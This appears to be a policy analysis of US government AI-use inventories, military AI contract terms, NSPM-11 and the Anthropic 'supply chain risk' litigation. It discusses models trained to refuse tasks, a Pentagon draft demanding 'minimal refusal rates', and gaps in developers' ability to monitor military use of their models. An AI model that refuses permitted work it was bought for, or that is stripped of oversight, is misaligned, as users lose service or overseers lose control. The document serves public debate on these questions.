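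Another inspector general, at the Small Business Administration, found a use missing from the agency's inventory altogether. The agency signed a $300,000 deal with the data company Palantir in January 2026 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, but did not list the pilot in its first inventory, which it posted in March, two months late. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent, and the inspector general disagreed. If an agency can leave out a project that has its own contract, its inventory is unlikely to capture a new use of an office chatbot that involves only a change in how someone words a request.

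In a third, less well documented case, two staffers used ChatGPT to select humanities grants for cancellation and approved its answers without review, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. It is unclear whether any agency listed this use in its inventory. Brookings notes that the inventories leave out AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative that began in 2025, so they may miss some consequential uses even if agencies report diligently.

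Inventories can also list uses by mistake. The Transportation Department once listed ChatGPT as a coding aid in air traffic control, but the Federal Aviation Administration then denied using it in any system (FedScoop's *FAA says it does not use ChatGPT in any systems*).

### Whether a yearly list can keep up

Inventories cost less than audits, and the public can read them. Brookings counted 21 agencies reporting in 2023 and 41 in 2025. Their most useful feature may be that others can check them. Brookings spotted the conflicting PATTERN labels because both offices had published theirs, and the Small Business Administration's inspector general could identify a missing entry because there was a list it should have been on. Progress is uneven, though. Friedler told FedScoop that the VA's 2025 entries had less detail on risk management than those from 2024.

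Inventories can omit a new use for months. If the benefits team starts ranking recipients in February, the agency might not publish the use until the following January, after nearly a year of sending review letters. OMB encourages agencies to update their public lists continuously but does not generally require updates between yearly reports.

Faster reporting would help with uses that the agency already knows about, but the VA case suggests that these are the smaller part of the problem. VA leaders knew that staff had the chatbots and had approved them for patient information, but they classified the product and left its clinical uses to individual judgement. A monthly inventory based on that classification would have contained the same entry each time.

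Listing tasks, as the Government Publishing Office does, comes closer to addressing the problem. Agencies cannot record every request, as OMB rightly says, but they could, for example, ask each office whether anyone uses the assistant on files about named people, and for what. The answers would depend on staff being candid. The VA intends to issue guidance on permissible clinical uses by April 2027, with penalties for inappropriate use. Those penalties may deter bad uses, but they also give clinicians a reason not to share their prompts.

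## US defence: use rules and contract terms

The OMB memos do not apply to national security systems, which include government networks and software used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has had other use restrictions: a White House framework that banned certain uses, a directive on autonomous weapons, and the terms of individual contracts. In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the framework and ordered the department to rewrite the directive. Contracts now determine much of what the military may do with a general-purpose model after buying it.

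### The 2024 framework and its repeal

Under President Biden, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied a memorandum known as NSM-25. DataGuidance, a compliance information service, calls the framework the national security counterpart to M-24-10, the 2024 civilian memo. It covered both existing and new AI. Its restrictions depended on what a system was used for, so an analyst could bring an approved product under a ban by giving it a new task.

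The framework prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose of tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. It also prohibited them from removing the human from steps critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with oversight by trained staff. "High-impact" uses were allowed but had to meet minimum standards for risk assessment, monitoring and training, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*.

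The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the phrase presumably covers it, since the framework was issued as part of NSM-25. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects that the new memorandum contains nothing comparable.

NSPM-11 has one sentence on forbidden uses, which bars national security agencies from using AI to suppress speech, to build in an ideological slant, or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The surveillance ban covers only what other rules already forbid. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems were to write a fuller policy within 90 days, by early September, that included reporting requirements and was as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate. A policy modelled closely on M-25-21 would restore impact designations but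 not the list of bans. Trump also ordered a classified annex, so the public may never see some of the restrictions.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. The department issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. It classifies weapons by the operator's role. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon can do the same while a person watches and can step in. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

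The directive does not ban any of these outright. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), nobody has formally defined that standard, and US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, but a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through that review (DefenseScoop, 2023).

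The directive governs weapons, and a language model is not a weapon. Suppose a targeting officer asks a chat assistant to read a week of surveillance reports and list the twenty vehicles most likely to be missile launchers. She picks six, and a semi-autonomous missile hits each one. The missile went through testing under the directive, but the assistant that narrowed several hundred vehicles to twenty did not, unless the department chose to treat it as part of the weapon.

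*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, proposes closing this gap. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone into the software that assigns targets to drones, and that the directive should cover any software able to select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would include a program that runs a drone swarm by itself, but not the officer's assistant, because she still chooses the targets. The assistant would remain outside the definition even if she approved every list within seconds and her judgment had become a formality.

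A weapon can also change category without a hardware change. Just Security describes drones made by the defence company Anduril that can reportedly find, track and attack a target on their own, but that operators use as semi-autonomous weapons by making the final decision themselves. If a commander dropped that step, the same drone would become an autonomous weapon. This is repurposing in much the same sense as the benefits ranking, except that the directive already has a category for the new use.

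NSPM-11 required the department to update the directive by early September 2026 and to review it every year after that. The department does not appear to have published the update.

The yearly use-case inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence services, so outsiders also have no list to check. M-25-21 could still cover the department's ordinary office systems, such as those for personnel, even though the inventory doesn't list them.

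### Three routes to a military user

Because there are few public rules on use, it matters a good deal who agreed to what, which depends on how the model reached the user. There are three main routes. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, describes the first two in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

The first is an ordinary contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. Most AI purchases use its rules for commercial products, which start from the supplier's standard terms, including its usage policy. The government can ask for broader rights than other customers get, but the supplier has to agree and often wants more money. If the AI comes as an upgrade to existing office software, the original agreement usually governs it, and changing the terms for AI means renegotiating the whole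 agreement. Another part of the rulebook lets buyers negotiate almost everything, but it is slow, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

The second route is an other transaction agreement, which the department uses for research and prototypes. Ordinary procurement rules do not apply, so there are no default terms on use, and each side gets what it can negotiate. In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling (CDAO, 2025). Tillipman identifies these as other transaction agreements.

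The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents from those deals, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies were to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which seems to cover any military task. They could receive briefings on missions and threats, and they agreed to run exercises forecasting the risks of their own models. This left them fairly well placed to foresee how the military would use the models, but it is unclear from the legible parts of the documents whether they could monitor that use.

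The third route is an integrator's platform. The developer licenses its model to a company such as Palantir, which builds the model into a product and sells that product to the military. The limits on use may then be spread across several contracts, as Tillipman notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). The developer's usage policy binds the integrator, but it binds the military only if the integrator's contract with the military includes those limits.

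| Route | Where the limits on use come from | Who can object to a use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial contract | The supplier's standard terms, unless the parties change them | The supplier |
| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the parties negotiate | The supplier, as far as the agreement allows |
| Integrator's platform | The integrator's government contract and its separate licence from the developer | The integrator; the developer only through the integrator |

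### Claude inside Maven

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reached classified networks through an integrator. It runs inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026, Tillipman cited a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the US campaign in Iran. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported the same month that US Central Command had used Anthropic's services for "target identification". Anthropic also had its own prototype agreement with the department, so two sets of terms covered the same model.

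Anthropic could have foreseen that its model would be used for targeting on a targeting platform, but it may not have known about individual uses. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. One interview answer is weak evidence of what the whole company can see, but a developer that cannot find out whether its model contributed to a strike cannot judge whether the use was permitted.

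The reported targeting does not obviously violate either of the restrictions Anthropic later fought over, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If a person approves each proposed target, the weapon is not fully autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Anthropic has said that neither use was ever part of its Pentagon contracts. So the Maven case is better evidence that developers lose track of how their models are used than that the military broke a restriction.

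The case also shows that a developer's refusal may achieve little once its model is inside someone else's product. Anthropic would not sign a follow-up deal for classified networks without explicit prohibitions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a decision that went to court. Central Command reportedly kept using Claude anyway. The department had meanwhile made Maven a formal program of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) cited reports that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems.

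### The January 2026 memo

The conflict began with an AI strategy memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He gave the department's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. He also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

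The first instruction is about contracts and the second is about models. Even if a contract allowed every lawful use, the model could still refuse some requests because of its training, or a filter could block them. Tillipman reads the second instruction as covering these technical limits too, and the wording supports her because it describes the kind of model the department should use. The instruction could also be read as not covering them, since a "usage policy" is ordinarily a document and a refusal learned in training is not.

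Any-lawful-use language lets the department use a model for any new legal purpose without asking permission, and the department is the first to judge whether a use is legal. The contract would not require another review if an assistant bought for logistics began suggesting targets.

The instruction is easier to apply to some procurement routes than others. In a commercial purchase, the supplier does not have to grant the military more rights than it grants other customers, so the department needs the supplier's consent. An integrator could promise to allow every lawful use and then find that its licence from the developer forbids some of them. Baker Botts described the same problem for small contractors under GSA's March draft.

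Other parts of the memo would weaken use restrictions less directly. Hegseth wants the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for each existing use. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. On a plain reading, that would let it waive parts of Directive 3000.09, though the memo does not mention the directive and a waiver for weapons would be drastic. The memo also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

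### What contract language followed

The department does not seem to have published a standard any-lawful-use clause. In October 2026 its pricing and contracting office sent acquisition leaders guidance on buying AI, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes it as support for Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and ideological neutrality. That demand is separate from the any-lawful-use requirement, though both appear in the same paragraph of Hegseth's memo. The publicly known terms come from individual deals.

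One document suggests the department wanted more than permission. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that a version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The evidence is mixed. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of that version. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. Either way, somebody at the department wrote the clause, so Tillipman was not alone in reading the memo as covering technical refusals.

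The 27 February amendment, which covers classified networks, provides for OpenAI engineers to work alongside military users, including at combatant commands. The government completely redacted its "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the Google and xAI documents, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which may contain one.

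NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued in June, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that military personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

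That goes slightly beyond the text. A sentence in a usage policy does not enable anyone to disable a system, and wanting a limit is not a repeated pattern of conduct. A filter that the supplier controls from its own servers is different because it does prevent use.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic was willing to accept lawful use except for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. These exceptions would have applied even where the government thought the use legal. The Pentagon objected that a private company would then decide which lawful operations were off-limits. OpenAI signed a contract within hours of the break with Anthropic. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces part of that contract and lists two similar red lines, plus a third for high-stakes automated decisions.

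| Use | Exceptions Anthropic sought | OpenAI's published terms, as amended on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance, lawful or not | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons, lawful or not | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
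| Other decisions | None | No taking over high-stakes decisions that need human approval under the same authorities |

OpenAI's red line, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", is unqualified. The contract term is narrower, because it applies only where some other rule requires human control. The obvious such rule is Directive 3000.09, but it requires appropriate human judgment, and Just Security points out that this standard does not oblige operators to be in constant control. A department lawyer could argue that no policy requires human "control" over a given weapon, so the term does not apply to it. The wording allows that reading, though it would be surprising if OpenAI had meant it.

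OpenAI also maintains that its contract holds the government to today's laws and policies even if they change later. In the published text, only the directive has a date, 25 January 2023, and it is cited in the sentence on testing autonomous systems. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the department loosens its policy when it rewrites the directive, the limit on directing weapons might loosen too, while the testing duty stays the same. Tillipman finds that the published excerpt gives limited support to OpenAI's claim, but the full contract might settle the point.

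### "Intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws"

The first version of the surveillance terms barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information as consistent with these authorities". It did not bar constrained monitoring, or monitoring of information that is not private, such as location records that anyone can buy from a data broker. Within days, after a public backlash, the parties added a ban on using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. They also specified that the ban covers deliberate tracking, including through commercially acquired personal data.

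The word "intentionally" limits the term to deliberate monitoring of Americans. An analyst might ask the model to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts and get an answer that includes the names, employers and travel of eleven relatives in Ohio. The term probably allows this, because nobody set out to monitor Americans. Tillipman worries that such incidental results could undermine the rule, because compliance would depend on how the user described the task. If a second analyst later asks the model to keep track of the eleven relatives, that is deliberate, and the term forbids it. The term therefore protects against a knowing change of purpose, but much less against a gradual one, where each request is slightly different from the last and no one ever decides to monitor anybody.

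The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" has two readings. The parties may be forbidding domestic surveillance and merely noting that the law does too, or they may be forbidding it only as far as the law does. Tillipman leans towards the second reading, because the rest of the agreement defines its limits by reference to law that the government interprets.

The explanatory sentence is some evidence for the first reading because it mentions the purchase of commercial data. Current law does not clearly forbid such purchases, so there would be little point in mentioning them if the ban covered only illegal surveillance. On that reading, OpenAI's term is in one respect wider than Anthropic's, since it covers deliberate tracking of any US person and Anthropic's exception covered only "mass" surveillance. Following forty protest organisers, for example, would plainly be tracking but might not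 be mass surveillance.

Anthropic's wording was also ambiguous. Just Security notes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, so the company and the department could have disagreed about whether a particular drone was fully autonomous. Anthropic and OpenAI differed mainly on who would settle such a disagreement. Anthropic reportedly wanted the power to enforce its own limits, while under OpenAI's terms the government applies the law first, and OpenAI can complain afterwards that the government has broken the contract. OpenAI relies heavily on filters that it runs itself.

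OpenAI also reports that the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This limit may be the easiest to check, because a supplier can usually tell which organisation holds an account but has to infer the purpose of a request. However, the affirmation appears in OpenAI's announcement and not in the contract language quoted there, and military commands outside those agencies also do intelligence work.

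### The May 2026 agreements

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called historic. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement describes the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

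The Decoder presumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. This is a guess, and the terms may differ somewhat, because Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. The Washington Times (2026) found it unclear what "lawful operational use" means in practice, or whether anyone would oversee the companies' compliance with privacy protections. With eight suppliers, the department can send a task to another model if one supplier objects. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in March that he expected at least one competitor to offer the government whatever it wanted.

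Tillipman's broader complaint is that Congress and the courts should settle these questions, because a contract binds only its parties, who can rewrite it privately. The OpenAI surveillance term, for example, changed over a weekend in response to public anger. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports on proposed rules that, if enacted, neither a supplier nor the Barrier Removal Board could waive.

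### GenAI.mil

Most military staff will never open Maven and are more likely to use a general-purpose model on GenAI.mil, the department's own platform for commercial AI models. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the department launched it in December 2025 for its three million personnel. That figure is the size of the workforce the platform should serve, and doesn't show how many people use it or what they ask.

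Hegseth's memo makes GenAI.mil one of seven priority projects and calls for its models to be available at every classification level, with the stated aim of spreading experimentation. The department will track how much people use its AI projects and how the projects affect missions, and will base future funding mainly on those measures. Offices can therefore improve their project's results by finding new uses for an assistant, but not by checking whether those uses are appropriate.

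Suppose the personnel office at an army base uses GenAI.mil to draft job descriptions and then, during a round of cuts, asks it to rank civilian employees for dismissal. Directive 3000.09 would not apply because no weapon is involved. If the platform counts as an ordinary office system, the ranking is presumed high-impact under M-25-21, as it would be in a civilian agency. The memo would not apply to a classified version of the platform. Any-lawful-use terms would leave the supplier no grounds to object. The department has no public inventory in which a journalist or an employee's lawyer might find the ranking, so the people best placed to notice it are the supervisors who asked for the cuts.

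## When a supplier and the government disagree about a use

Some contracts limit the lawful purposes for which the government can use a model, and suppliers sometimes learn that the government has exceeded those limits. They then have fewer ways to stop the use than they would with a private customer. Anthropic, which refused to give up its limits, has spent most of 2026 in court.

### Remedies under the contract

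Suppose the benefits agency bought its assistant under an ordinary contract that forbids using it for eligibility decisions. The supplier finds out that caseworkers are ranking recipients with it and complains. The agency replies that caseworkers use the ranking only to choose whom to review, so the term does not apply. According to Tillipman, the supplier must then normally keep performing and seek relief later under the Contract Disputes Act. That can take months or years, during which caseworkers can keep ranking recipients, and the remedy is usually money.

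Damages are also a poor remedy for this kind of breach. The supplier might recover the higher price of a broader licence, but its own loss may be close to nothing. The people whose payments stopped are not parties to the contract and get nothing from the claim.

The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transaction agreements. The parties may copy its procedures into their agreement but do not have to, so a supplier that did not negotiate a right to suspend service over a forbidden use probably does not have one. A developer that sells to the government through an integrator can complain only to the integrator.

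A supplier with a right to terminate can withdraw the tool. In the benefits case, doing so would also end the letter-drafting, which nobody objects to, and would not reverse any reviews. In wartime, termination may not be possible. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

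### How the Anthropic dispute began

According to Anthropic's court filing, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the Pentagon had used Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but dropped the others. It argued that Claude was not safe for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was out of date.

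The dispute worsened after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Media reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

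The Venezuelan episode is the closest the case comes to a dispute over repurposing. An executive questioned one use of the model, and the department treated the question as evidence that the company was a risk. That gives suppliers that want to keep their contracts a reason not to question how the government uses their models.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the any-lawful-use language from his January memo. The company refused publicly on 26 February.

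### Two designations and a government-wide ban

On 27 February, President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing deployments. The same day, Hegseth announced that the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The law firm Taft's bulletin *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) notes that such labels had been used before, including against foreign technology firms. GSA removed Anthropic from USAi and from the schedule through which agencies buy commercial products, so civilian offices that had never wanted Claude for weapons or surveillance also lost access to it.

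The formal determination followed on 3 March and was based on two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a defence system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers agencies generally and refers to "any person". Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review action under the 2018 law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March.

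| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2-1, 25 September 2026 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using the company, a contradiction that Anthropic raised in court.

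### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in a preliminary order in March and again in a final judgment on 27 August. She found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. She reasoned that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was not "consistent with a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

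Lin accepted every claim except that Trump had exceeded his authority, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court. She also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

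Lin's ruling gives suppliers only limited protection. She wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". On that view, the government may drop a supplier because it dislikes the supplier's limits on use, but it may not then try to ruin the supplier's other business.

### The District of Columbia ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which Judge Gregory Katsas wrote and Judge Neomi Rao joined. The decision depends on the act's definition of a supply chain risk. Such a risk exists if "any person" might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, take data out of it, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to "deny" the product's function, among other effects.

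The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On these meanings, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design so as to deny a function when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The court noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the argument over a military operation abroad had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority considered this irrelevant because the company shapes each new version in training and the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber".

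The act also requires the government to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer suggested an obvious one at the hearing in May. The government could decline to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. The majority answered that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid an inquiry into every possible use of Claude by each of his main contractors. That may be reasonable for a department in the middle of a war, but it also implies that nobody at the Pentagon had a practical way to separate acceptable uses of a general-purpose model from worrying ones.

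The majority also excused the lack of advance notice, reasoning that an earlier chance to respond would not have helped Anthropic, which had since argued its case to the department and lost in June.

### The dissent

Judge Karen Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the definition alone. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the act covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". That definition does not cover a contractor that openly states its limits and keeps to them.

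She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The warning seems logically sound, because on the majority's reading any company that trains its model to refuse requests appears to meet much of the definition. A supplier's protection then depends on whether the Secretary judges exclusion necessary for national security, and courts review that judgment with deference.

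The textual arguments are more evenly matched than Anthropic's supporters acknowledge. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list and used "any person" where the older military statute uses "adversary", and both choices favor the majority. But Henderson better explains the law's purpose. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

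### Speech or a contract term

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit relied on the order of events, set out in an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in July 2025. Negotiations continued after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an article in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only after Anthropic refused the term, so the majority concluded that the refusal was the cause.

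In her March order, quoted in Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment*, Lin instead inferred that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising its "contracting position in the press". On that account, the change in February was that a private negotiation became a public dispute.

The timeline cannot fully show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026), a blog post published before either final ruling, argued that the designation was pretty obviously meant as punishment, but that it was less obvious the punishment was for speech. Hegseth's post on 27 February supports both explanations, since he attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and also demanded access for every lawful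 purpose.

### What the courts left open

Both rulings can stand for now. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which has a narrower definition, but held that they did not control the 2018 act. Claude therefore remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, while the San Francisco judgment removes the wider bans.

Both cases were about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses a contract term. Neither court had to decide whether mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons would be lawful, or whether the Venezuelan operation broke Anthropic's terms. The cases also don't settle what a supplier may do when it discovers a forbidden use under a contract already in force, which is the position the benefits agency's supplier would be in.

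Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. An appeal in the San Francisco case had been pending since April, before the final judgment, according to a brief from Industry Trade Associations (2026).

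### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In September 2025, Microsoft stopped a use of its product by Israel's defence ministry, without any court involvement. On 6 August, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, had reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system had been running since 2022.

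Microsoft learned of the use from the press, although the recordings were on its own servers. A review it had published in May 2025 found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft commissioned another review from outside lawyers.

The investigators did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft treats that content as private. They used Microsoft's business records, such as accounts, internal documents, emails and messages. From these they confirmed parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled specific subscriptions. He acknowledged that the Guardian's reporters had sources with information Microsoft could not access.

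Billing records can show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data, but not that the data are phone calls. They would show even less for a chat assistant, since generating a ranking for a caseworker takes about as much computing as generating a long letter. Microsoft could connect its records to a use because someone else had described that use.

Microsoft's remedy was narrower and faster than anything in the Anthropic case. Microsoft ran the servers, so it could switch off particular services without affecting the rest of its work for the ministry, whereas Anthropic says it cannot reach Claude once it is on classified systems. But the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, some weeks before Microsoft acted.

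A US supplier might not be able to do the same in the United States, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to stop any company from cutting off AI that the military depends on.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon holds that it must be free to use technology it has acquired for any lawful purpose, and that it cannot have vendors ruling on missions one by one. Commanders answer for operations to their superiors, to Congress and in the end to voters, while a software company answers to its shareholders. The company also knows less, since it may see a request but not the mission, the intelligence behind it or the lives that depend on a quick answer. The D.C. Circuit took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.

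This is a good argument against a supplier's veto during an operation, but a much weaker one that the government's own view of the law is enough. The government can answer to Congress or a court only if someone there knows about the use, and most military uses of AI are secret. The argument also doesn't show why a department that dislikes a supplier's terms needs to do more than buy elsewhere.

Suppliers make two separate arguments for refusing a use. The first is that the model is not reliable enough for it. The developer has tested the model and knows some of the ways it fails, so when Anthropic warns that Claude is not dependable enough to select and attack targets on its own, it is giving technical advice that it is best placed to give. A buyer can overrule that advice, but it is hard to see why the developer should have to sell the model for that use. The second argument is that a company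 may decline work it thinks is wrong, even if the work is legal and its product would do it well.

Both arguments are strongest before the sale, when the government can choose another product. They are weaker in cases of repurposing, when the supplier objects to a new use after an army has built its planning around the model. The conscience argument would also let a handful of companies limit public power according to their owners' views, and a different owner could just as easily want fewer limits. A supplier's refusal achieves little if a competitor steps in, as OpenAI did.

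Tillipman argues that neither side should settle these questions in a contract. The people affected by surveillance or a strike never signed the contract, cannot enforce it, and often cannot read it. A statute would bind the department whichever supplier it used, regardless of that supplier's bargaining power at the time. This is the most convincing of the three positions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, because the objection to those uses is the same no matter whose model is used.

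Legislation has its own weaknesses. Congress is slow, and a statute that names specific uses can miss later ones, just as an agency's list can. The Anthropic case also shows that general wording can apply to situations its drafters may never have discussed.

### What Congress has considered

Existing law mostly requires the military to report. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for regular reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also states as policy that AI should not compromise human control over the president's nuclear decisions.

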